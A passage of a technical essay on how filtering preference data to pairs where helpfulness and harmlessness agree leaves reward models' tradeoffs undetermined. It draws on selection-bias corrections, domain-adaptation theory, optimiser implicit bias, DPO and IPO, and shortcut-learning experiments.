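$$X_i'\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(Z_i'\gamma), \qquad \lambda(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Each quantity has a counterpart in preference filtering:

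| Quantity | Counterpart in preference filtering |
|---|---|
| $Y$ | How strongly a labeller prefers A to B |
| $X$ | The difference vector |
| $\beta$ | The weights on helpfulness and harmlessness |
| $D$ | 1 if the pair passes the filter, 0 if not |
| $Z$ | Measured features that affect whether it passes, such as the number of annotators |
| $\gamma$ | How much each of those features matters |
| $\sigma$ | The spread in preferences that the scores do not explain |
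| $\rho$ | The correlation between unmeasured influences on the preference and on passing |
| $\lambda$ | The correction term, which is larger for pairs that were unlikely to pass |

Suppose a friendly tone, which neither score measures, makes A more attractive and also makes annotators more likely to agree. Let $\rho$ be 0.5 and $\sigma$ be \$1. As in the earlier example, people would pay an average of \$1.70 to get A instead of B at (2, 1), and \$1.30 at (1, 2). If 98% of the pairs at (2, 1) pass the filter but only 50% of those at (1, 2) do, $\lambda$ is about 0.05 at (2, 1) and 0.80 at (1, 2). The average payments in the retained data are about \$1.72 and \$1.70, so someone who ignored the filter would estimate a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.70.

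Heckman treats this bias as the result of leaving a variable, $\lambda$, out of the regression. To correct it, the analyst estimates $\gamma$ from both retained and dropped cases, calculates $\lambda$ for each retained case, and adds $\lambda$ to the outcome equation. A developer using this method must therefore keep a record of the dropped pairs, but does not need their labels.

The correction does not help when the filter is strictly based on the signs of the scores. Agreement pairs always pass, so $\lambda$ is zero and there is no bias to remove. Conflict pairs never pass, so any prediction about them comes from $X'\beta$ and relies on the assumption that the same weights apply to both kinds of pair.

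### Reweighting and overlap

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, while the right answer for each input stays the same. A filter on inputs alone causes this kind of shift. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss on each training example by $P(x)/Q(x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often input $x$ occurs in use and $Q(x)$ is how often it occurs in training.

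Suppose 40% of the pairs in use are conflict pairs, and the filter keeps 5% of those and all of the agreement pairs. Conflict pairs make up 3.2% of the resulting training data. Giving each conflict pair a weight of 12.4 and each agreement pair a weight of 0.62 restores the original balance. It also makes the estimates noisier, since 10,000 pairs with these weights are about as informative as 1,900 pairs with equal weights.

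If the filter lets no conflict pairs through, $Q(x)$ is zero for all of them and the weight is undefined. Choosing a very large weight would not help, because there is no example to multiply. For a loss $\ell(x)$, the reweighted total is

$$\sum_{x:\,Q(x)>0} Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\ell(x) = \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>0} P(x)\,\ell(x)$$

Conflict pairs are missing from both sides, so two models that differ only on those pairs have the same total. Reweighting therefore requires overlap, meaning every input that occurs in use must have some chance of occurring in training. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls the method "inapplicable when the target domain is not covered by the source".

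*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) considers a milder version of this problem. People can compare only the items they encounter, so popular items appear in too many comparisons, and an analyst who ignores this may mistake exposure for preference. The paper's method corrects for this by giving more weight to comparisons that were less likely to be observed. This can work for niche products, which a few people encounter, but not for pairs that a filter always removes.

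### Two rules that fit the same data

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) that no learning algorithm can reliably infer the correct answers on cases missing from its training data without further assumptions. In their construction, the training cases and the target cases do not overlap. Two labelling rules agree on every training case and give opposite answers on every target case. The learner gets the same data under either rule, so it cannot tell which one is correct. If its answers are wrong on a share $e$ of target cases under one rule, they are wrong on $1-e$ under the other, so its error is at least 50% under one of the two rules.

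The same construction applies to an agreement filter. A labeller who always puts helpfulness first and another who always puts harmlessness first give the same label to every pair in which one response is better on both, and opposite labels to every conflict pair. A model that picks the more helpful response in 80% of conflict pairs is wrong on 20% of those pairs by the first labeller's standard and 80% by the second's.

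Showing the learner unlabelled conflict pairs would not solve the problem, because the theorem holds for any number of unlabelled target cases. It is also not enough for the removed cases to closely resemble the retained ones. In one of the paper's examples, training and target cases alternate along a line at very small intervals, but all the training cases have one label and the target cases have the other.

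Ben-David and colleagues also cite an earlier result showing that learning can succeed if a single rule available to the learner works well on both sets of cases, and if the sets are close by a measure based on where the available rules disagree. An agreement filter violates the closeness condition. If the available rules are weighted sums with positive weights, they can disagree only on conflict pairs. These pairs make up none of the training data and all of the target cases, so the distance between the sets is as large as possible.

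This is a worst-case theorem, and few developers want one objective to take absolute priority in every conflict. A learner with sensible prior assumptions may do much better than chance, but any advantage comes from those assumptions, because the filtered labels fit both rules equally well.

Reweighting can also fail when there is some overlap. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks whose data differ only in the labels on the target cases. Reweighting reduces the error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

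### Using a known formula

Extrapolation is possible if the developer knows what form the preferences take. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents a theorem for models that have the correct form but unknown parameters. Under certain conditions, ordinary maximum likelihood copes with covariate shift without any reweighting. The excess error on target cases is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(I_0 I_1^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

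where $n$ is the number of training labels, and $I_1$ and $I_0$ measure how much a label from the training cases and the target cases reveals about the parameters.

In the two-objective example with logistic noise, labels split evenly between (2, 1) and (1, 2) would give about 26 times as much excess error at (2, −2) as the same number of labels collected at that point. If the developer cleans the labels until no mistakes remain, $I_1$ falls to zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

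For filters that depend on the outcome, Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression*, provide a method with a stronger guarantee. One of their examples is a study of earnings that included only families with incomes below one and a half times the poverty line. They assume that

$$y = \beta^\top x + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The learner sees a case only if $y$ falls in some set $S$. The algorithm starts with a guess for $\beta$. For each retained case, it simulates outcomes from the current guess until one falls in $S$, then adjusts $\beta$ to bring the simulated outcomes closer to the real one. With $k$ variables and $n$ retained cases, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, even if the filter removes 99% of the data.

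Besides the linear formula, the guarantee requires that the algorithm can check whether any given outcome would pass the filter, that the retained cases had a reasonable chance of passing, and that their inputs vary in every direction. Daskalakis and colleagues note that no meaningful estimate is possible without some assumption about $S$.

These conditions could hold for preference data with strength ratings. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs in which one response leads on both objectives and the labeller's rating favours that response. Then $S$ is the set of positive ratings. Most pairs in which one response leads on both objectives would pass this filter, and the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) are different enough to determine both weights. If the developer records only wins and losses, every retained label is the same, so the method cannot estimate the weights.

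The linear formula would also fail if there were a safety threshold. The developer could add a term for responses that cross the threshold and estimate the term's size from the ratings, but would first need to know that the threshold exists and where it is.

### Adding up separate contributions

A weaker assumption is that each objective makes its own contribution to a response's value and that these contributions add up. They need not follow straight lines. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study models of the form

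$$f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

They prove that such models can extrapolate to new combinations of features if each feature covers a similar range in training and in use and the features are not too closely tied together in training. They describe their assumptions as stylised.

An agreement filter can leave the objectives too closely tied together. In an extreme case, every winner is both helpful and harmless, and every loser is neither. These two scoring rules would then fit equally well:

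| Response | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful and harmful | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Helpful and harmless | 8 + 2 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Helpful but harmful | 8 + 0 = 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Unhelpful but harmless | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

Both rules are additive and cover the full range of each objective, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the dilemma in the last two rows.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly which missing combinations a related kind of additive model can recover. One of its datasets contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, each on water or land. A classifier trained on waterbirds on water and landbirds on both backgrounds can also classify waterbirds on land. By the same logic, the score of one helpful but harmful response would distinguish between the two rules above. But training only on combinations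 that share no attribute, such as waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, does not determine the scores for the other two combinations.

Real agreement pairs are usually more varied than this. The winner may be fairly helpful and very harmless, or very helpful and fairly harmless, as long as the other response is worse on both. With numerical ratings and enough variety, an additive model could recover the tradeoff. Noise-free win-or-loss labels are still not enough, because doubling the contribution of helpfulness would not change the winner of any agreement pair.

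When values interact, an additive model can fit the remaining cases perfectly and still be wrong about the removed ones. Suppose a detailed safe answer is worth 10, a brief safe answer 2, and a brief unsafe answer 0. Detail adds 8 to a safe answer, so an additive model would also value a detailed unsafe answer at 8 and prefer it to the brief safe one. But a developer who wants detail to count only in safe answers would value the detailed unsafe answer at 0.

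*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), which applies its methods to pre-trial risk assessment, makes additivity an explicit assumption by ruling out interactions above a certain order. It then limits how quickly each contribution can change, which gives a range of possible values that widens with distance from the data. A sharp safety threshold violates any such limit because the value jumps at the threshold.

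Some methods allow interactions between variables. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) recovers the effects of unseen combinations, such as combinations of drugs, from data in which each variable is active on its own. The result holds only for a particular class of interactions and requires numerical outcomes. In preference data, the closest equivalent would be pairs that differ on one objective and tie on the others, but a strict agreement filter drops those pairs.

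### Comparisons through a third response

A learner can sometimes infer a preference between two responses from comparisons of each with a third. Of the three earlier replies to a request for someone's contact details, A and B each scored higher than C on both objectives, so A–C and B–C can be agreement pairs, while A–B is a conflict pair. Suppose 95% of people prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A leads C by 2.94 points and B leads C by 1.99, so A leads B by 0.95 and 72% of people should prefer A to B.

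This inference works even if the values interact, because each response has its own score and any safety threshold can affect that score. It requires at least three responses to the same prompt, or a model that can relate responses across prompts. It also relies on labelling mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so it would fail under the constant error rate in Shubatt and Yang's model, or with labels without mistakes, which would show only that both responses beat C.

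*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) provides a general theory of such inferences. It shows that Bradley-Terry training fits the choice probabilities only on pairs that occur in the data. How well the scores extend to other pairs depends partly on connectivity, which is low if two reward functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons but differ widely on the test responses. The paper's upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

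For rewards that are weighted sums, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. In the two-objective example, equal numbers of pairs at (2, 1) and (1, 2) give the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 4.5 and 0.5. The smaller one belongs to the tradeoff direction, (1, −1). Adding equal numbers of conflict pairs at (2, −1) and (1, −2) makes both eigenvalues 2.5. Removing the conflict pairs therefore cuts connectivity from 2.5 to 0.5, and the lost information is about the exchange rate.

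Pukdee and colleagues tested their theory by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They evaluated all the models on UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from a Skywork reward model:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4 |
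| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2 |

The two safety datasets had the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy. This fits the theory, but four datasets are not much evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it matched the test data. In simulations, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pairs whose losing option was too easy to reject lowered connectivity. An agreement filter may have a similar effect, but the experiments did not test one.

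Asking labellers a different question can also make more of their preferences recoverable. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices can identify correlations between preferences for different responses, which pairwise choices cannot. If labellers had to choose the best of A, B and C, most would pick A or B, and their choices would directly reveal a tradeoff. A strict agreement filter would have to drop this question too.

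### Extrapolation by neural networks

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Outside the training range, the predictions of these networks quickly approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. In tests, straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions.

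The slope of such a line can still be wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that when the true function is linear, the network learns it everywhere if the training data cover every direction. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs in the training data were always positive, always negative or constant. Their example is a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of animal and background are missing.

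Agreement pairs leave out directions in the same way. Swapping the two responses flips both signs of the difference vector, so these pairs cover only the directions in which both differences are positive or both are negative. A linear model could learn both weights from ratings at (2, 1) and (1, 2). A ReLU network could fit the same ratings and still have the wrong slope in the direction of (2, −2).

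The paper shows that with two inputs, four training examples can be enough to learn a linear function, provided they consist of two perpendicular vectors and their opposites. But any vector perpendicular to (2, 1), such as (1, −2), is a conflict pair. Without conflict pairs, only pairs that differ on one objective and tie on the other can meet the condition.

The proofs assume extremely wide two-layer networks, numerical labels and a squared loss. Reward models for language are much deeper, read text instead of two scores, and usually learn from comparisons between responses, so the theorems do not predict what a real reward model will do with a dilemma. But they show that a tendency to extrapolate in straight lines is not enough to recover a tradeoff, even in a simple case. Training data that covered every direction would still not let such a network predict a safety threshold outside the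 training range, because a straight line cannot reproduce a jump.

### Why a filtered test set looks reassuring

Developers often test a reward model on held-out pairs from the same dataset. If those pairs have passed the same agreement filter, a model that always puts helpfulness first and one that always puts harmlessness first would both score 100%. Suppose that 40% of the pairs in use are conflict pairs, and that the developer prefers the more helpful response in 70% of those. The models' real accuracies would then be 88% and 72%, but even a larger filtered test set would not show the difference.

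Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. If a blood test detected 95% of advanced tumours but only 40% of early ones, a study of patients with advanced tumours would report a detection rate of 95%. In a clinic where half the tumours are early, the rate would be about 68%. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that studies recruiting sick and healthy people separately often include patients whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice.

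Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978. They argued that a study of a diagnostic test needs a broad range of both sick and healthy patients, or the test may seem better than it is at confirming and ruling out disease. Two of their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Doctors had high hopes for both tests but were later disappointed. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought better study design might have prevented this.

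Statistical corrections to the test score have the same limitation as corrections to training. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* reports that ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing, is heavily biased under covariate shift. The paper corrects for this by reweighting the held-out examples, which again requires some examples of every kind that occurs in use.

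The right label for a conflict pair depends on the exchange rate the developer wants. It can't be checked independently, the way a doctor can often settle an unclear case later with a biopsy or by following the patient. So someone must decide how to label conflict pairs before a test can include them. The developer can use these labels for testing alone and still train only on agreement pairs.

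## What optimisation selects when many tradeoffs fit the data

If the training data contains only pairs in which one response is both more helpful and more harmless, every positive weighting of the two values fits the data. Training still produces a single model, and how that model responds when the values conflict depends on the inductive bias of the training method. For simple models, researchers have worked out exactly what that bias is.

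### The maximum-margin solution

Suppose a reward model gives each pair the score $w_1 h + w_2 s$, where $(h, s)$ is the winner's lead on helpfulness and harmlessness. Training minimises the logistic loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Clean agreement pairs are linearly separable, meaning that some weights rank every pair correctly. Doubling such weights always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and gradient descent keeps increasing the weights. Only the ratio of the weights affects which response scores higher, so the learned tradeoff is the ratio that the weights approach as they grow.

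Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the size of the weights grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction converges to the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot d_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every training pair } i$$

where $d_i$ is the difference vector of pair $i$. This is the maximum-margin solution. Among all weight vectors of the same length, it gives the winner the largest lead in the pair where that lead is smallest. The starting weights make no difference in the limit, and neither does the step size, provided it is small enough.

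The proof relies on the fact that, under the logistic loss, a pair's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score rises. Late in training, only the pairs with the lowest scores still have much effect. The final weights are a nonnegative combination of those pairs' difference vectors.

Two small training sets show what this means for a dilemma at $(2, -2)$, where response A is more helpful and response B is more harmless:

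| Training pairs | Maximum-margin weights | Helpfulness share | Score at (2, −2) | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 2/3 | 0.4 | A |
| (1, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) | (0.2, 0.4) | 1/3 | −0.4 | B |

With weights of (0.4, 0.2), the pairs in the top row score 1, 1 and 1.4, so all meet the constraint. The weights equal 0.2 × (2, 1), so the shortest difference vector alone determined them. Replacing that one pair with (1, 2) reverses the model's choice, even though neither training set contains a judged tradeoff.

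The bias does exclude extreme tradeoffs. Since the final weights are a nonnegative combination of the training pairs, the exchange rate must lie between the lowest and highest ratios of $h$ to $s$ in the data, here 1/3 and 3. But those ratios depend on which responses the developer sampled, and don't measure how much anyone values either objective.

The units matter too. If the developer doubles the scale of the harmlessness scores, the top row's pairs become (2, 2), (1, 6) and (3, 2), and the maximum-margin weights become (0.25, 0.25). The same dilemma is now at $(2, -4)$ and scores −0.5, so the model picks B even though the responses and labels haven't changed.

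Convergence is also very slow. The distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. If training on the top row starts from zero weights, then when the model is almost 99% confident about the pair (2, 1), helpfulness still has only about 55% of the weight, which is barely enough to pick A.

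Early in training, the number of pairs of each kind matters more than the margin. Suppose the top row's data contained a hundred copies of (1, 3) instead of one. The maximum-margin solution would be the same, but the first step would be proportional to (105, 302), so the model would strongly favour harmlessness and pick B. By a rough calculation, it would need billions of steps to switch to A. If the developer stopped training much sooner, the mix of agreement pairs would determine which option the model picks.

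### Other optimisers and deeper networks

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that this changes the solution, with Adam maximising a margin that measures a weight vector by the size of its largest entry rather than by its ordinary length.

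For agreement pairs, that solution always gives both objectives equal weight, because raising either weight to the limit increases every pair's score. Both training sets in the table would then lead to an exact tie at $(2, -2)$. What counts as equal weight again depends on the units, so the tie isn't neutral. Doubling the scale of the harmlessness scores would double the importance of harmlessness.

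That theorem leaves out a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, $10^{-8}$ by default in the PyTorch library. With the constant included, Adam eventually approaches the same solution as gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that Adam first comes close to the equal-weights solution and gets near gradient descent's solution only much later. If the step size shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps, this delay grows exponentially as the constant gets smaller. The equal-weights solution is therefore more relevant in practice.

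The solution Adam selects can also depend on how many training examples it uses per step. The proofs assume that every step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives examples in which Adam, using one example per step, converges to gradient descent's solution instead. Changing the batch size, which most engineers would consider a matter of efficiency, could therefore change the exchange rate a model learns between two values.

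Some of this theory extends to deeper networks. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that networks of any depth with only linear layers reach the same maximum-margin direction. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, cover a class of nonlinear networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. They show that if the direction of the weights converges, its limit satisfies the standard conditions for a maximum margin. The type of margin depends on the optimiser. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends similar results to networks without this scaling property.

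These results are weaker than the linear theorem. In a nonlinear network, a point can satisfy the conditions without having the largest possible margin, and many solutions may satisfy them. The margin also concerns the network's weights, and Soudry and colleagues note that it is generally unclear how a preference for certain weights translates into a preference for certain outputs.

A language model reads text, not the numbers $h$ and $s$, so nobody can calculate its exchange rate as in the table. It also starts from pretrained weights, which a short period of preference training may not override. Its tradeoff probably still depends on details unrelated to anyone's values, such as which agreement pairs are in the data, how strongly the network represents each objective, and which optimiser the developer uses. This is an inference, since the theorems do not cover preference training of a real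 language model.

### Confidence without evidence

Clean labels also affect how confident the model becomes. Once the weights are close to the direction (0.4, 0.2), further training mostly makes them larger. When the score at (2, 1) is 3, the model is 95% confident about that agreement pair and gives A a 77% chance of winning the dilemma at (2, -2). Doubling the score to 6 raises A's chance to 92%, and doubling it again to 12 raises it to over 99%. With the other training set, the model would become just as confident in B.

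Growth in the weights makes the model more confident on both the agreement pairs and the dilemma. The unanimous labels justify that confidence only on the agreement pairs, because the model has no new evidence about the tradeoff.

Soudry and colleagues observed similar growth in a small image classifier. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the size of its weights roughly doubled. Its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its average loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because it became much more confident in its remaining mistakes.

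### How clean labels weaken DPO's penalty

In DPO, the parameter $\beta$ is supposed to keep the model close to its starting point. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) shows that this stops working when the labels are unanimous. If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley-Terry model can match that 100% probability only with an infinite difference in scores. The best-fitting language model then gives $y'$ a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is.

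This can happen even when people disagree, because a pair labelled by a single annotator always looks unanimous, and every pair that passes a unanimity filter appears to have a certain winner.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained toy models that chose among three actions. When one action had beaten both of the others, DPO moved all the probability to it, however strong the penalty was. When an action had never won a comparison, DPO reduced its probability to zero. They expect this case to be common in real data, where many responses appear only once.

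They also explain why RLHF may be less affected by this. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the penalty on the language model still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

The effect on a dilemma is less obvious, because the filter removed the pair that would have trained the model on it. Recall the three replies to a request for someone's contact details, in which A and B each beat C on both objectives but conflict with each other. Suppose DPO trains on A–C and B–C, and can adjust the probability of each reply separately. If the two pairs appear equally often, C's probability falls towards zero, but the ratio of A to B stays as it was in the starting model. If A–C appears twice as often, A's score ends up higher than B's by $\log 2$. Since DPO's score is $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio,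 the odds of A against B change by a factor of

$$2^{1/\beta}$$

The odds double at $\beta = 1$ and rise by a factor of 1,024 at $\beta = 0.1$. At the lower value, the model would therefore almost always answer with A, only because the dataset happened to include more comparisons between A and a poor answer.

A real language model shares its weights across responses, so these exact factors will not apply. But *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a related problem. In its example, DPO can learn the wrong ranking even from unlimited data, depending on how often each pair appears.

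Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a replacement. It trains the model towards a fixed, finite gap between winner and loser, whose size depends on $\beta$. If two responses start out equally likely and every label favours the same one, DPO gives the winner 100% of the probability at any $\beta$, while IPO gives it 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. In the example with three replies, IPO would leave the ratio of A to B unchanged, however often each pair appeared.

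But a finite gap does not determine the exchange rate. Fitting the same fixed gap to every pair in the two linear training sets gives helpfulness 54% of the weight in one set and 46% in the other, so the verdict at $(2, -2)$ still reverses. In the example with three replies, the choice between A and B depends on the starting model.

Later experiments confirm that DPO can drift too far, though the evidence for IPO is mixed. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tests language models on arithmetic puzzles, DPO needed a large $\beta$ to train stably. Even with the best $\beta$, it did no better than the starting model on unfamiliar puzzles. IPO was less sensitive to $\beta$. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on HH-RLHF with either method significantly lowered scores on unrelated tests of mathematics and common sense.

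*Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that DPO can lower the probability of both the winner and the loser, which shifts probability to responses outside the training data. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) considers mathematical solutions, which have clear-cut labels. Right and wrong solutions often share many words, so pushing the probability of a wrong one towards zero can make the model worse overall. Similarly, a helpful reply that loses because of one unsafe sentence may share most of its useful content with the winner.

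### Experiments with cues that coincide

Image experiments show more directly which rule a neural network learns when several fit the data equally well. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple pictures in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. For example, one class might contain only small red squares and another only large blue ellipses. The researchers then tested the networks on other combinations, such as a large red ellipse, to see which cue they followed.

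The researchers trained three kinds of network, each ten times from different random starting weights. All three relied mainly on colour, two of them so completely that their accuracy on the other cues was about 33%, the score for guessing among three classes. The third also learned to use scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied mainly on scale instead.

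The training data did not favour any cue, yet the runs agreed closely with one another. Retraining with new random seeds would therefore not have revealed that the labels fit shape just as well.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute this order to the simplicity of the cues. They estimated the complexity of each cue by finding the smallest network that could memorise its labels. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters could not fully memorise orientation. Theory suggests that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

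They tested this by starting training near a solution that used a particular cue. Networks that started some distance from a shape, scale or orientation solution drifted to colour, while those that started far from a colour solution usually returned to it. This is good evidence that colour solutions are more common, but shape came ahead of scale by this measure, the reverse of their order in the main experiment. Four cues are also too few to establish a general law.

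The preferences were weaker in photographs of faces. When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, the networks generally relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used a cue the researchers had not labelled. A reward model trained only on cases where helpfulness and harmlessness agree could likewise rely on something other than either, such as response length.

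Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained a network on images that contained both a low-level cue, a scattered pattern of pixels, and a symbolic one, a combination of plus signs and crosses. Either cue was enough to identify the class. The network scored 96% when only the pattern was present and 33%, the level of guessing, when only the symbols were. It ignored the symbols even though it could learn them perfectly when trained on them alone, which took 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the pattern.

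Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how reliably an easy cue predicted the label. They added textures to photographs of ten kinds of object and trained simple classifiers on features from fixed, mostly pretrained networks. The correct label was always the object:

| Texture during training | Accuracy when texture and object match as in training (%) | Accuracy when they conflict (%) | Follows texture when they conflict (%) |
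|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the object no more often than chance | 57.9 | 56.9 | 4.9 |
| Always matches the object | 100.0 | 11.4 | 85.5 |

The classifier with perfect accuracy on ordinary test images was by far the worse one when the cues conflicted.

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks in two stages. Networks that first saw textures unrelated to the objects classified 30.5% of conflicting images correctly. After one pass through a second dataset, in which texture was highly predictive, their accuracy on these images fell to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero. If preference training behaves similarly, a model that learns a tradeoff from conflict pairs could lose it during later training on agreement pairs alone. That remains to be tested, and these networks were much smaller than current language models.

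### Whether values differ as colour and shape do

The image results suggest that if some moral considerations are easier to learn than others, a model trained on agreement pairs will favour the easier ones in a dilemma. This is an inference, because none of these experiments involved moral judgements.

A refusal is usually easy to recognise from its first few words, and a long, detailed answer is also easy to recognise. It is harder to tell whether a chemistry explanation would help someone make a weapon, or whether a confident medical answer is misleading. If the safer response in most agreement pairs also has a more cautious tone, a model could learn to reward the tone and pay little attention to the actual risk. It might then prefer a cautious-sounding answer with a dangerous detail to a blunt but safe one.

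In the maximum-margin example, doubling the scale of harmlessness shifted the choice towards B because a larger-scale feature can separate the pairs with smaller weights. This suggests that a network that already represents one value strongly may fit the data more easily by relying on that value, just as the image networks relied on colour.

One reason for doubt is that Scimeca and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, whereas a language model's pretraining already includes a great deal of text about honesty, harm and kindness. That pretraining may make a subtle value as easy to use as an obvious one. Park and colleagues show only that pretrained features don't prevent a classifier from following an easy cue. Another reason is that the image networks had to name a single class, while a reward model can give some weight to every value it detects.

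Developers could test whether simplicity affects value tradeoffs by training a separate reward model on each objective and measuring how quickly it learns, or how small a model can learn that objective. They would then train another reward model on pairs where the objectives agree and see which objective it favours on held-out pairs where they conflict. If it consistently favoured the objective that was easier to learn, even after the developers put the scores on comparable scales, this would be strong evidence that simplicity has an effect.

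## How pretraining and written principles fill the gap

Pretraining makes some answers to a dilemma more probable than others before the model sees any preference pairs. Ideally, RLHF and DPO both preserve the odds between two responses that score equally, while a lead of $\Delta$ points multiplies the higher-scoring response's odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If a model initially gives response A three times as often as response B, it will still do so after training if the reward model scores them equally. But at $\beta = 0.1$, B needs a lead of only 0.11 points to become as likely as A. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the reward model scores pairs unlike those in its training data, and the reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model too.

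### Value biases in reward models

Two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, scored one-word answers to the question "What is the greatest thing ever?" The model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the model built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a general pattern.

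They took ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, and wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They then used the models to score words from a list that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

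The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did as answers to the positive questions, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Each Gemma model's ten highest-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

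The difference was already present in the underlying language models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between two language models' log-probabilities as a reward, as in DPO, but gave little weight to words that were unlikely under both models. They compared Llama and Gemma models of many sizes in 21 combinations. In every combination, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" for Llama relative to Gemma, and the gap between the two words generally grew with model size.

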